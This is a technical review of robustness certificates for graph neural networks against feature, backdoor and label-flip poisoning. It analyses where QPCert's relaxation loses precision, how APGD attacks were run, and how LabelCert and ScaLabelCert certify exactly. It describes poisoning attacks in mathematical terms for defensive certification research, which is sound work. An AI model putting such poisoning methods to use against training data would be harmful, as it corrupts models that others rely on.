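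With more than two classes, QPCert trains one SVM per class to separate that class from the rest, and solves a separate program for each. The solutions can use different poisoned features, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all the SVMs. This loosens the certificate further.

### A node that QPCert cannot certify

A small backdoor example shows how the intervals lose precision. Take a linear kernel, $Q_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$, and $C=0.1$. Up to a factor of two, this is the kernel of SGC, a GCN without ReLU units, on a graph with no edges between different nodes. The labelled nodes are

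$$x_1=(3,1)\ \text{with label}\ +1,\qquad x_2=(3,-1)\ \text{with label}\ -1,$$

and the test node is $(0,1)$. Suppose the defender has verified both labelled nodes, so the attacker can change only the test node, by up to δ in each feature.

The kernel entries for training are $Q_{11}=Q_{22}=10$ and $Q_{12}=8$. With both multipliers at their maximum of 0.1, each labelled node has a margin of $0.1\times(10-8)=0.2$. This is less than 1, so the optimality conditions hold with $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=C$ and $v_1=v_2=0.8$.

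The test node's score is then

$$C\,\langle \tilde x_t,\,x_1-x_2\rangle = C\,\langle\tilde x_t,(0,2)\rangle .$$

The first feature cancels, so only changes to the second feature matter. In the worst case, the attacker lowers the second feature from 1 to $1-\delta$, which leaves a margin of $C(2-2\delta)$. The prediction is therefore robust for every $\delta$ below 1.

QPCert bounds the two kernel entries separately. Both labelled nodes have $\|x_i\|_1=4$, so

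$$\tilde Q_{t1}\in[1-4\delta,\;1+4\delta],\qquad \tilde Q_{t2}\in[-1-4\delta,\;-1+4\delta].$$

The program combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second, and its minimum is

$$C\big[(1-4\delta)-(-1+4\delta)\big]=C(2-8\delta).$$

The certified radius is 0.25, a quarter of the true radius. At δ = 0.5, the true margin is 0.1, but the program's minimum is −0.2.

The program's solution is impossible in the real problem. $\tilde Q_{t1}$ reaches its lowest value only when the test node's first feature is $-\delta$, and $\tilde Q_{t2}$ reaches its highest value only when that same feature is $+\delta$. Each value is possible on its own, but no single test node produces both.

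The certificate becomes looser as the feature component shared by the two classes grows. If the first feature of both labelled nodes were $k$ instead of 3, the true radius would still be 1, but the certified radius would be $1/(k+1)$, or 0.1 for $k=9$. The certified radius can therefore be smaller than the true radius by an arbitrarily large factor. In the original example, subtracting $(3,0)$ from the features of all three nodes beforehand would make the certificate exact without changing the test score.

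### Where the relaxation loses information

The constraints on $Z$ replace a product of two unknowns with linear inequalities without losing precision for each entry taken on its own, because every allowed $Z_{ij}$ equals $\alpha_j$ times some kernel entry in the interval. If $\alpha_j$ is positive, that kernel entry is $Z_{ij}/\alpha_j$, which lies within the interval. If $\alpha_j$ is 0, the constraints force $Z_{ij}$ to be 0, which is the product for any kernel entry.

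QPCert loses precision when there are several kernel entries, because one feature matrix determines them all but the program lets each vary independently within its interval. Sabanayagam and colleagues, several of whom also developed QPCert, call its reformulation "not exact" and its certificates incomplete. Their program for label poisoning avoids these intervals because flipping a label does not change the kernel.

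Some of the resulting kernels can't come from any set of features. Suppose the attacker can also move the two labelled nodes in the example by δ = 0.5. The bounds then allow both nodes to have a squared length of 6 while their inner product is 12.5. This is impossible, because the inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which here is 6.

A real kernel is also symmetric, but the program doesn't enforce this. The same entry appears in $Z_{12}=\alpha_2\tilde Q_{12}$ and in $Z_{21}=\alpha_1\tilde Q_{21}$, and the program may use a different value in each. To isolate the effect, consider two labelled nodes with opposite labels, $C=1$, and these kernel entries:

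$$Q_{11}=Q_{22}=10,\qquad Q_{12}\in[6,8],\qquad Q_{t1}=11,\qquad Q_{t2}=10.$$

With a symmetric kernel, the two multipliers are equal, and the test node's margin is $1/(10-Q_{12})$, which is at least 0.25. The program can instead set $Q_{12}$ to 6 in one product and 8 in the other. The multipliers then become about 0.31 and 0.35, the margin falls to about −0.08, and the certificate fails.

ReLU units cause a further loss within single entries. An entry of $E$ has the form

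$$E_{ij}=\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}}\;\kappa_1(z),\qquad \kappa_1(z)=\frac{z(\pi-\arccos z)+\sqrt{1-z^2}}{\pi},\qquad z=\frac{\Sigma_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}}}.$$

QPCert bounds each term of this expression separately. For the lower bound, it uses the smallest possible $z$ in the first term and the largest possible $z^2$ under the square root. If $\Sigma_{ii}=\Sigma_{jj}=1$ and $\Sigma_{ij}$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the true minimum of $E_{ij}$ is 0.42, but QPCert's lower bound is 0.30.

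Much of this loss is avoidable. $E_{ij}$ increases with both $\Sigma_{ij}$ and $\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}}$, so over given intervals it is smallest when both are at their lowest and largest when both are at their highest. Evaluating the full expression at those two points, with $z$ kept between −1 and 1, gives tighter bounds with almost no extra computation, though they would still bound only one entry at a time.

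### What the tightness theorem guarantees

Gosch and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that the bounds on kernel entries are tight for networks with linear activations, such as SGC. The certificate can still be loose. In the example, the kernel is linear and the attacker can reach each bound separately, but the certificate misses three quarters of the true radius.

The proof gives cases in which a perturbation reaches the bound. For example, if the features of node $j$ are all positive and the attacker adds δ to every feature of node $i$, then $\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ rises by exactly $\delta\|x_j\|_1$, so no smaller bound based only on δ and $\|x_j\|_1$ would be valid for all features.

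For a particular dataset, even a single bound can be unattainable. When the attacker controls both labelled nodes and δ = 0.5, the upper bound on $\tilde Q_{12}$ is 12.5 but the true maximum is 12, because the second features of the two nodes have opposite signs. Mixed signs are common in practice. For example, the artificial graphs that Gosch and colleagues use have normally distributed features, which take both signs.

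Averaging over neighbours similarly loosens QPCert's bounds. Suppose a node's aggregated features are the mean of $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which is $(3,0)$. Its inner product with a node that the attacker controls can change by at most 3δ. QPCert bounds the inner product for each neighbour separately and then averages the bounds, which gives 4δ.

The theorem's proof also omits a term on the diagonal of the kernel. When the attacker controls only one node, the proof sets the interaction between perturbations to zero, but that node's inner product with itself includes the squared length of its perturbation. For $x_1=(3,1)$ and δ = 0.5, the squared length of $x_1$ after the attack is at least $2.5^2+0.5^2=6.5$, so QPCert's lower bound of 6 is valid but no perturbation reaches it.

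The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks at all, hence the suspicion that the certificate is tighter for SGC.

### Restoring the links between entries

Any extra constraint that holds for every admissible dataset keeps the certificate valid and can only tighten it. One candidate is to require that the kernel be positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries are the inner products of some set of vectors. This would rule out the impossible value of 12.5 above, but it would not help certify the uncertified test node. At δ = 0.25, QPCert's solution sets $\tilde Q_{t1}$ and $\tilde Q_{t2}$ to 0, and a vector at right angles to both labelled nodes produces those values. The constraint ensures that such vectors exist, but they may be further than δ from the original features.

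A more direct remedy is to put the perturbation itself into the program. Let $\eta_k$ be the change to feature $k$ of the test node, and let $W_{jk}$ stand for the product $\alpha_j\eta_k$. In the example, this gives

$$Z_{t1}=\alpha_1+3W_{11}+W_{12},\qquad Z_{t2}=-\alpha_2+3W_{21}-W_{22}.$$

The following constraints hold for every real product and tie all the $W$s to the same perturbation:

$$|W_{jk}|\le\delta\alpha_j,\qquad |W_{jk}-C\eta_k|\le\delta(C-\alpha_j).$$

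When $\alpha_j=C$, the right-hand constraint forces $W_{jk}=C\eta_k$. Both multipliers equal $C$ in the example, so the first feature cancels, as it should. The minimum becomes $C(2-2\delta)$, and the certified radius rises from 0.25 to 1.

These constraints are weaker for multipliers strictly between 0 and $C$, so they work best when $C$ is small and most multipliers equal $C$. On real graphs, Gosch and colleagues already used the smallest $C$ whose validation accuracy was within one standard deviation of the best, to shorten the solver's running time.

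The same idea can enforce symmetry by using one variable for $\tilde Q_{12}$ in both products. This would not help immediately in the symmetry example, because the multipliers are about a third of $C$ and the constraints leave too much slack. Splitting the interval helps. Running QPCert once with $Q_{12}$ between 6 and 7 and once between 7 and 8 gives minimum margins of 0.10 and 0.16. Both are positive and the two runs cover the whole interval, so the node is robust.

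Splitting also works for features. In the backdoor example, dividing the range of $\eta_1$ into $n$ equal parts and bounding the kernel separately in each gives a certified margin of

$$C\left(2-2\delta-\frac{6\delta}{n}\right).$$

Splitting a single feature into two parts raises the certified radius from 0.25 to 0.4, and splitting it into ten raises it to about 0.77. But nodes in Cora-MLb have 384 features, and splitting each in two would produce $2^{384}$ combinations.

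Adding the perturbations as variables avoids listing those combinations in advance, but makes the program much larger. If the attacker controls only the test node, Cora-MLb needs 384 variables for the perturbations and 7,680 for their products with the 20 multipliers, compared with 541 variables in the original program. If the attacker also controls a tenth of the unlabelled nodes, this adds about 46,000 perturbations and more than 900,000 products. The kernel entries for pairs of labelled nodes would then also contain products of perturbations, and ReLU kernels would need further approximation.

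A recent exact method shows how hard it is to keep all the links. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) makes the poisoned data, the weights and every gradient step variables of one program, and keeps the products of these variables. Any feasible solution is a real attack, and the optimum is the worst case for a given random seed and data order. The method doesn't assume an infinitely wide network.

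Their experiments covered only single-layer linear models, with at most 320 training points and ten input features. On 100 synthetic points, Gurobi could find the worst label flips and prove they were the worst within an hour only when the attacker flipped at most five labels. With more flips, the solver's bound at the time limit was still a valid certificate, but not an exact one.

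## How close does QPCert come to the accuracy observed under attack?

Gosch and colleagues compared QPCert with an attack on small synthetic graphs. Certified accuracy nearly equals accuracy under attack when δ is small, but the gap widens as δ grows. Gosch and colleagues plotted both accuracies but did not report the size of the gap as a number.

### The synthetic graphs and the attack

Each graph has 200 nodes in two classes, and each node has seven features. The class means differ by about 0.57 in every feature, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the features alone separate the classes poorly. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability 3.17%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.74%. A typical node therefore has about four neighbours, and about four in five of them are in its class. Gosch and colleagues chose these values so that a classifier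 needs both the features and the edges to do well.

Each graph had 80 labelled and 120 unlabelled nodes. The attacker controlled 20% of the nodes open to attack, either 16 labelled nodes or 24 unlabelled ones. On these graphs, δ is a fraction of the distance between the class means, so δ = 0.1 lets the attacker move each feature by about 0.057.

The attack was APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Each step computes the kernel from the current poisoned features, trains the SVM on it and scores the test nodes. It then computes the gradient with respect to the features through the trained SVM, updates the features, and projects them back into the budget. Computing this gradient is possible because Gosch and colleagues trained the SVM with QPLayer, a differentiable solver for quadratic programs.

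Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both equal clean accuracy at δ = 0, so their closeness at small δ is weaker evidence of a tight certificate than it looks. Suppose an attacker needs δ = 0.10 to change a node's prediction, but QPCert can certify the node only up to 0.05. The node contributes to the gap only between those two values, because the certificate covers it at smaller δ and a perfect attack changes its prediction at larger δ. A certificate that reached only half the δ needed to change each node's prediction would still look tight at small δ if small perturbations could change few predictions.

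### One poisoned dataset or one for each node?

QPCert is a sample-wise certificate, so it allows the attacker to choose different poisoned features for each test node. Gosch and colleagues do not specify whether they ran APGD separately for each test node or used it to optimise one poisoned dataset against all of them. They define the poisoner's goal as maximising misclassification among the test nodes, which suggests a single dataset.

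Both versions give a valid upper bound, but when the attacker must use a single poisoned dataset for all test nodes, part of the gap may be impossible to close, and that part can grow with δ. Suppose an attacker can shift the scores by up to δ, but only all in the same direction. Half of the test nodes have a score of 0.8, half have −0.8, and all are classified correctly. At δ = 1, an attacker who poisons the data separately for each node can flip every prediction. An attacker limited to one dataset can flip only half of them, because the same shift moves the other half further from the decision boundary. The gap would then be 50 points even with an exact certificate and the best possible joint attack.

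In this example, there would be no gap at any δ below 0.8, because neither attacker could break anything. The mismatch therefore makes the curves agree at first and then separate, as a loose certificate would. Attacking each test node separately would remove the ambiguity. This should be feasible on these graphs, because each attack step only requires training an SVM on 80 nodes, and Gosch and colleagues have published their code.

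### How much of the gap could come from a weak attack?

APGD avoids several weaknesses that make attacks on edges unreliable. It perturbs continuous features, so it doesn't have to round fractional edges to whole ones. It also directly attacks the infinitely wide model that QPCert certifies, and it accounts for training, so its success doesn't depend on whether poisoned data transfer from one model to another.

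A gradient-based attack can still miss the worst case. The effect of poisoned features on a trained SVM is not convex, so the attack can stop at a local optimum. Also, a multiplier at 0 or at its maximum $C$ usually stays there when the features change slightly, so the gradient can't be used to tell whether a larger change would move it. Gosch and colleagues used one attack, with the settings its designers had recommended for test-time attacks, and had no exact solution to check it against. Nobody has measured how far the accuracy under this attack lies above the true worst-case accuracy.

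### How much could come from the relaxation?

Gosch and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap comes from the relaxation, but it can be roughly estimated for SGC, the linear network, from how they generated the graphs.

In one example, a test node has four neighbours, all clean and of its own class, and an attacker poisons a labelled node elsewhere in the graph. SGC averages the features of the test node and its neighbours. The damage is limited by δ times the sum of the absolute values of those averages, or about 3.0δ for seven features. QPCert takes the absolute values before averaging, which prevents positive and negative noise from cancelling and raises the limit to about 5.8δ. Both limits are then multiplied by the same weight, which depends on the poisoned node's own neighbours.

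If the multipliers stay at $C$, QPCert therefore allows for about twice the damage that is possible, and its certified radius for such a node is about half the true radius. The assumption is reasonable for most labelled nodes, because Gosch and colleagues set $C$ to only 0.01 on these graphs, which keeps most margins below 1. Poisoned nodes with several labelled neighbours would loosen the certificate further, as would ReLU units.

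A factor of two is enough to produce a visible gap at moderate δ, even with a perfect attack that treats each node separately. The relaxation therefore probably causes much of the gap. The published curves are not enough to confirm this, because a weak attack or one that targets the nodes jointly would also produce a gap.

### What QPCert still certifies on real graphs

A loose lower bound can still be useful if it is high enough. Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on three real graphs:

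| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-MLb | 1,235 | 2,601 | 2 |
| WikiCSb | 4,660 | 72,806 | 2 |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 8,158 | 7 |

WikiCSb consists of the two largest classes in a graph of Wikipedia articles. On both two-class graphs, only ten nodes per class had labels.

In the hardest test, the attacker could poison every labelled node. If changes to the features were unlimited, no certificate could prove any prediction robust, because no trustworthy training data would remain. QPCert covers changes of up to δ, and it certified a non-trivial share of predictions on all three graphs.

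In this test, every GNN had higher certified accuracy than the MLP on the two-class graphs. Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so this does not prove that the GNNs are more robust. Proving that a GNN is more robust would require an attack that lowers the MLP's accuracy below that GNN's certified accuracy.

However, there is good reason to expect the GNNs to do better. Nodes in Cora-MLb have about four neighbours each, and only 20 nodes are labelled, so nearly all of a labelled node's neighbours are unlabelled and therefore clean. If a GNN averages a poisoned node with four clean neighbours, the average moves by at most δ/5, while an MLP trains on the full change of δ.

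The comparison is more conclusive when the attacker poisons only unlabelled nodes, which doesn't affect the MLP baseline. A GNN whose certified accuracy exceeds that baseline is better than the MLP, however loose QPCert is, because the GNN's true robust accuracy is at least as high as its certified accuracy. With 10% of the unlabelled nodes of Cora-MLb under attack, nearly all the GNNs had certified accuracy above the baseline for δ up to about 0.1. If a GNN's certified accuracy is below the baseline, the comparison is inconclusive.

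On WikiCSb, the GNNs also outperformed the MLP up to a certain δ. However, their certified accuracy could drop sharply even though the attacker controlled only 2% of the unlabelled nodes, or about 93 articles.

Backdoor attacks remove the MLP's protection, because the attacker can change the test node itself. Most GNNs then had clearly higher certified accuracy than the MLP, even when all the other poisoned nodes were unlabelled and the MLP trained on clean data. Averaging is again a plausible explanation, since a GNN also uses the neighbours' features, while an MLP uses only the altered features of the test node.

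Gosch and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen nodes on Cora-ML, which has seven classes, and found lower certified radii than on the two-class graphs. When the attacker controlled 5% of the unlabelled nodes, only SGC had a higher certified accuracy than the MLP.

Some of this drop may come from solving a separate program for each class, since the solutions can use different poisoned features. Suppose the predicted class scores 0.6 and its closest rival 0.2. One poisoning lowers only the first score, to 0.3, and another raises only the second, to 0.5. The predicted class still wins by 0.1 under either poisoning, but QPCert compares the 0.3 from one with the 0.5 from the other, so it cannot certify the node. Having more classes also makes the problem harder because the attacker has more wrong answers to aim for. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

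### Can QPCert rank architectures?

SGC did especially well on WikiCSb, and on Cora-ML it was the only GNN to beat the MLP baseline. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the certificate is tighter for SGC. SGC's kernel has no ReLU terms to bound, so these results may reflect a tighter certificate rather than a more robust network.

QPCert loses precision when it bounds the ReLU terms of a GCN, and the loss depends on how similar two nodes are. If the nodes' averaged features have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, and the attacker can lower the inner product slightly, then before the final averaging over neighbours, QPCert's lower bound on the GCN's kernel entry falls about 24% faster than the entry itself can. At an inner product of 0.8, it falls about 42% faster. A GCN and an SGC with the same true robustness could therefore have visibly different certified accuracy.

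Running the same attack on both networks would help distinguish the explanations. If SGC had higher certified accuracy but the attack did equal damage to both, a tighter certificate would be the more likely reason. If the attack reduced the GCN's accuracy below SGC's certified accuracy, SGC would certainly be more robust.

The tightness theorem also covers a linear version of APPNP, a network that processes each node's features separately and then spreads the results over the graph. The APPNP in the experiments contains ReLU units, so it does not share SGC's advantage.

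GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracy of all the GNNs. Gosch and colleagues attribute this to the networks' summing over neighbours. That explanation fits GIN better than GraphSAGE, because the GraphSAGE in these experiments takes the mean over the neighbours and then adds the node's own features. Without an attack to provide the upper bound, the low certified accuracy is weak evidence about either network's true robustness.

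Comparisons within one architecture avoid some of these problems, and Gosch and colleagues regard them as safer. For example, the team varied the number of edges in the synthetic graphs and let the attacker poison unlabelled nodes. For a GCN, more edges raised certified accuracy when δ was below 0.05 and reduced it considerably when δ was larger.

Even in this comparison, the certificate's tightness can change with graph density. In the earlier estimate for SGC, QPCert overstated the damage by a factor of about 1.9 for a test node with four neighbours. With eight neighbours the factor is about 2.3, because more noise cancels in the real average but not in the bound. Some of the drop in dense graphs may therefore come from the looser certificate. The gain at small δ is more reliable, since it appeared in the denser graphs despite their looser bounds.

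A similar pattern appeared in APPNP, which has a setting for how much weight a node's own features receive. When the attacker poisoned unlabelled nodes in Cora-MLb, a higher weight reduced certified accuracy for δ below 0.1 and raised it for larger δ. This makes sense because a network that relies less on its neighbours gains less from clean ones and loses less to poisoned ones. When the attacker poisoned labelled nodes instead, the effect did not reverse.

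The regularisation constant $C$ is another reason for caution when comparing architectures. Gosch and colleagues found that changing it had little effect on accuracy but could strongly affect certified robustness. On the real graphs they tuned $C$ separately for each architecture, and on WikiCSb it ranged from 0.1 for one GCN variant to 5 for SGC. The models in a ranking on that graph therefore differ in $C$ as well as architecture.

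### Running times

Certifying a node in Cora-MLb usually takes up to a minute on a single processor, so certifying all 1,215 unlabelled nodes could take about 20 hours. Each new δ or set of poisoned nodes requires a new run. Nodes in the synthetic graphs took about as long each. On Cora-ML, each node took at least about a minute on two processors. At the upper limit of ten hours per node, the 100 nodes that Gosch and colleagues tested would take 1,000 hours, which helps explain why they did not test more.

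The number of labelled nodes determines the size of each program. By Gosch and colleagues' formula, a synthetic graph with 80 labels gives 6,961 variables, 160 of them binary. For Cora-ML they report 20 labels per class, or 140 in total, which gives 20,581 variables, 280 of them binary. But they also report 2,925 unlabelled nodes, which leaves only 70 labelled. With 70 labels, the programs would be smaller than those for the synthetic graphs, and size could not explain why some took hours. Solving a separate program for each of the seven classes would not explain it either, since that only multiplies the time by seven.

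### Later work

Most research since QPCert addresses other threat models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the same link between wide networks and SVMs to compute the smallest number of label flips that changes a prediction. Like the earlier certificate for label poisoning, their method has no feature intervals to tighten.

The ensemble certificate by Gosch, Chen and colleagues covers changes to labels and edges, but it cannot replace QPCert because it assumes that the features are clean. The method assigns a node's label and edges to parts of the training data based on the node's features. An attacker who altered those features could move the node's label and edges to other parts all at once, which the guarantee does not cover.

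The exact program by Sosnin and colleagues comes closest to a test of relaxed poisoning certificates. In every experiment they ran, existing methods that relax each training step certified 0% of test points. QPCert was not among those methods, since it does not work step by step. Sosnin and colleagues also solved one problem of roughly the size needed to check QPCert. They trained a model on 80 flowers from the Iris dataset, each with four measurements, and let the attacker replace any eight flowers with arbitrary points. Tighter bounds helped the solver prove a limit on the damage but hardly helped it find the worst attack. A separate search that retrained the model on many candidate datasets found strong attacks quickly and greatly shortened the proof.

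A similar check looks possible for SGC on the synthetic graphs, which also have 80 training points. SGC is linear, so the trained SVM can be written as seven weights, one for each feature. An exact program would need about 1,100 products of two unknowns, half to compute the weights from the poisoned features and half to compute the margins. Solving it for each test node would give the true sample-wise robust accuracy and show how much of the gap comes from QPCert and how much from APGD. The Iris problem had fewer features and only 16 training steps, so a solver might not finish on this one.

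## Does the gap vanish for label poisoning?

The gap vanishes for infinitely wide networks. Flipping training labels doesn't change the features or edges, so the kernel stays fixed and the program doesn't need the intervals that make QPCert loose. LabelCert, the certificate that Sabanayagam and colleagues built for this threat model, is therefore exact. If the program's minimum is positive, the prediction is robust, and if it is negative, the solution gives a set of label flips that changes the prediction. Certified accuracy therefore equals accuracy under the strongest possible attack. However, LabelCert only works on graphs with few labels, and its published results don't include networks of ordinary width.

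### Products that can be linearised exactly

LabelCert follows QPCert in replacing the network with an SVM and its training with optimality conditions. Suppose there are two classes, and write $\tilde y_i$ for the possibly flipped label of node $i$, which is +1 or −1. The test node's score and the main optimality condition are

$$f(t)=\sum_i \tilde y_i\alpha_i Q_{ti},\qquad \tilde y_i\sum_j Q_{ij}\,\tilde y_j\alpha_j=1+u_i-v_i .$$

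Every $Q$ is now a known constant, so the only difficult terms are the products of labels and multipliers. In QPCert, both factors of the difficult product vary continuously, and linear constraints can't describe such a product exactly. Here, one factor is a label with only two possible values, so multiplying by it either leaves a number unchanged or reverses its sign.

LabelCert introduces a variable $z_i$ for $\tilde y_i\alpha_i$ and requires

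$$|z_i|\le\alpha_i,\qquad |z_i-C\tilde y_i|\le C-\alpha_i .$$

If $\tilde y_i=1$, these constraints give $z_i\ge\alpha_i$ and $z_i\le\alpha_i$, so $z_i=\alpha_i$. If $\tilde y_i=-1$, they give $z_i=-\alpha_i$. The optimality condition also multiplies $z_j$ by the label of node $i$, so LabelCert adds a variable $R_{ij}$ for $\tilde y_i z_j$:

$$|z_j+R_{ij}|\le (1+\tilde y_i)\,C,\qquad |z_j-R_{ij}|\le (1-\tilde y_i)\,C .$$

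A label of +1 forces $R_{ij}-z_j$ to be zero, and a label of −1 forces $R_{ij}+z_j$ to be zero. In each case, the remaining constraint holds automatically because $z_j$ lies between $-C$ and $C$.

A budget of $r$ flips becomes the constraint $\sum_i(1-y_i\tilde y_i)\le 2r$, since each flipped label adds 2 to the sum. The program has three binary variables per labelled node, one for the label and two for the optimality conditions, so 20 labelled nodes require 60 binary variables.

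### How few flips it takes

Sabanayagam and colleagues used ten labelled nodes per class on the two-class graphs, so one flip changes 5% of the labels. On Cora-MLb, with one flip, the sample-wise certificate proved 79.1% of predictions correct and robust for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP. Four flips were enough to change any prediction of any of the networks, and three were enough on the two-class version of Citeseer.

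Because these figures are exact, they allow safer comparisons between architectures. SGC's unusually good results with QPCert may have come from tighter bounds. LabelCert doesn't have this bias, and when Sabanayagam and colleagues averaged the rankings over all budgets, SGC still ranked above the GCN on Cora-MLb, two-class Citeseer and the synthetic graphs. SGC's advantage is therefore real for label flips, though this doesn't show whether it is also real for poisoned features. The advantage is small on Citeseer, and SGC ranked last at the largest budget on the synthetic graphs.

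Graph density is a similar case. With QPCert, looser bounds could have caused part of the drop in certified accuracy for dense graphs. The bounds for label flips are exact, yet denser graphs again helped at small budgets and hurt at large ones.

Even with an exact certificate, the results vary with which nodes are labelled. Sabanayagam and colleagues averaged over five random choices of these nodes, and APPNP's 79.1% has a standard deviation of 10.9 points. As in the QPCert experiments on real graphs, they also tuned $C$ separately for each network.

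The exactness also depends on the solver, which works with rounded numbers. An independent check on the two-class graphs would take little compute, because 20 labels allow only 6,195 ways to make up to four flips, and training an SVM on 20 points is quick. Sabanayagam and colleagues call it infeasible to try every set of labels beyond one or two flips. That is more realistic for the full Citeseer graph, where six classes and 120 labels give about 35 million ways to make three flips.

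### One set of flips for all nodes

To certify many nodes collectively, LabelCert adds a binary variable $c_t$ for each test node, equal to 1 if the node's prediction changes. The program maximises the sum of these variables, and all the nodes share the same flipped labels. If the clean score of node $t$ is positive, the link between $c_t$ and the poisoned score $p_t$ is

$$l_t\,c_t\le p_t\le h_t(1-c_t),$$

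where $l_t$ and $h_t$ are the lowest and highest scores possible. Setting $c_t=1$ forces the score to zero or below, and setting $c_t=0$ forces it to zero or above.

The programs are much slower to solve. A sample-wise certificate on Cora-MLb took seconds to minutes, while the collective one took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days for only 50 test nodes.

These are the certified ratios on Cora-MLb, which also count misclassified nodes:

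| Labels flipped (of 20) | GCN | SGC | APPNP | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 62.4% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 42.8% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 45.2% | 42.0% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 38.8% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0.4% | 17.2% |

The second flip lowers the GCN's ratio by about 31 points, but going from three flips to six lowers it by only about five. Sabanayagam and colleagues found this plateau to some degree on every dataset. It was most pronounced on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs without node features, where the GCN's ratio stayed at 42.0% from three flips to six. On two-class Citeseer, the ratio fell steadily from 41.6% to 21.6% over the same range. Making synthetic graphs denser produced a plateau, but the MLP also had one on the synthetic data, so graph structure can't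 be the whole explanation, and they leave the cause open.

The plateau may occur because a few flips in the same direction push nearly all predictions into one class. This breaks the predictions for the other class, and more flips in that direction break no others. The attacker would choose the direction that breaks more predictions, so slightly under half would survive, as on Cora-MLb and Polblogs. Breaking the rest would require reversing both classes at once, which takes many more flips. If so, nearly all the flips the solver chooses on the plateau should come from one class.

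It would also mean that the plateau offers little protection. If an attack makes a model put every node in the same class, more than 40% of its predictions stay the same, but the model is useless as a classifier.

### A relaxation that lost almost nothing

With more than two classes, LabelCert trains one SVM per class. The exact program links the SVMs so that each flipped label changes to the same new class in all of them. It needs $3Km+K-1$ binary variables for $K$ classes and $m$ labelled nodes, or 2,165 for Citeseer.

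Sabanayagam and colleagues also tried a relaxation that solves a separate program for each class and lets the attacker choose different flips in each. QPCert treats multiple classes in the same way. Here, though, the exact answer was available for comparison. These are the certified accuracies on Citeseer:

| Labels flipped (of 120) | GCN, exact | GCN, relaxed | SGC, exact | SGC, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
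| 0 | 66.0% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 35.3% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The relaxation never produced a gap of more than 0.6 points, and for two GCN variants with skip connections there was no gap. Sabanayagam and colleagues suspect that the best attack usually moves labels from the predicted class to its closest rival. If so, being able to choose other flips for the remaining classes would hardly help the attacker.

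This directly measures how loose a relaxation is, and QPCert has no such measurement. But it covers only budgets at which robustness was collapsing anyway, so the two certificates had little room to differ. On Cora-ML, the exact program was too slow to run, and the relaxed one took about 20 minutes per node and, in rare cases, up to six hours.

On Citeseer, flipping one well-chosen label out of 120 was enough to change the GCN's prediction for most of the nodes it had classified correctly.

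### From infinite width to a real network

LabelCert's results all concern the infinitely wide model. Sabanayagam and colleagues bounded how far a finite-width network's output can be from that model's, taking the network's depth and activation function into account. The bound is proportional to $R^{3L+1}$, where $R$ is the distance the weights move during training and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. This is $R^4$ for one hidden layer and $R^{13}$ for four. The bound also contains constants that nobody has worked out, so it can't be used to check whether a given network is wide enough.

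An experiment could at least show how much this matters. Training an ordinary GCN on the worst-case labels the solver finds for the infinitely wide model would give an upper bound on that GCN's worst-case accuracy. Attackers already work similarly. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* notes that label attacks typically use gradients or replace the GNN with a linearised or NTK model. If the GCN's accuracy fell as far as LabelCert predicts, the infinitely wide model would be a good guide to the attack. If it fell much less, either the GCN would be more robust or its worst-case labels would be different.

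The exact program by Sosnin and colleagues avoids the problem by encoding the training steps of a finite model, but so far it has handled only small linear models. No exact certificate against label flips currently exists for GNNs of ordinary width.

### When exact certification takes polynomial time

Solving LabelCert's program can take exponential time, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues put its limit at 100 to 200 training labels. ScaLabelCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, removes the need for a mixed-integer solver when $C$ is small enough that, for every training point $i$,

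$$C\sum_j |Q_{ij}|\le 1 .$$

The left-hand side is the largest margin that point $i$ could have under any labelling. If no margin can exceed 1, the SVM always gains by raising a multiplier, so all the multipliers equal $C$ however the attacker flips the labels. The score then becomes

$$f(t)=C\sum_i \tilde y_i Q_{ti}.$$

The problem no longer involves training, and each label contributes a fixed amount. Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 to the predicted class. The total is 9, and flipping a label subtracts twice its contribution. Flipping the most helpful label leaves 1, so no single flip can change the prediction. Flipping the two most helpful labels leaves −5, so two flips are enough. Computing the certificate therefore only requires sorting the contributions and flipping the largest ones first until the total changes sign.

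With several classes, the method calculates how many flips each rival needs to overtake the predicted class. It doesn't check whether a third class ends up ahead of both, but this doesn't affect the final answer. If a third class does end up ahead, the same flips also put it ahead of the predicted class, so its own calculation gives a number no higher than the rival's.

The trade-off is a less flexible classifier. It weights all training points equally and compares only their similarity to the test point, whereas an ordinary SVM gives more weight to points near the boundary between classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe its accuracy as competitive on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photos in ten classes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues count the loss of clean accuracy as one of the method's drawbacks.

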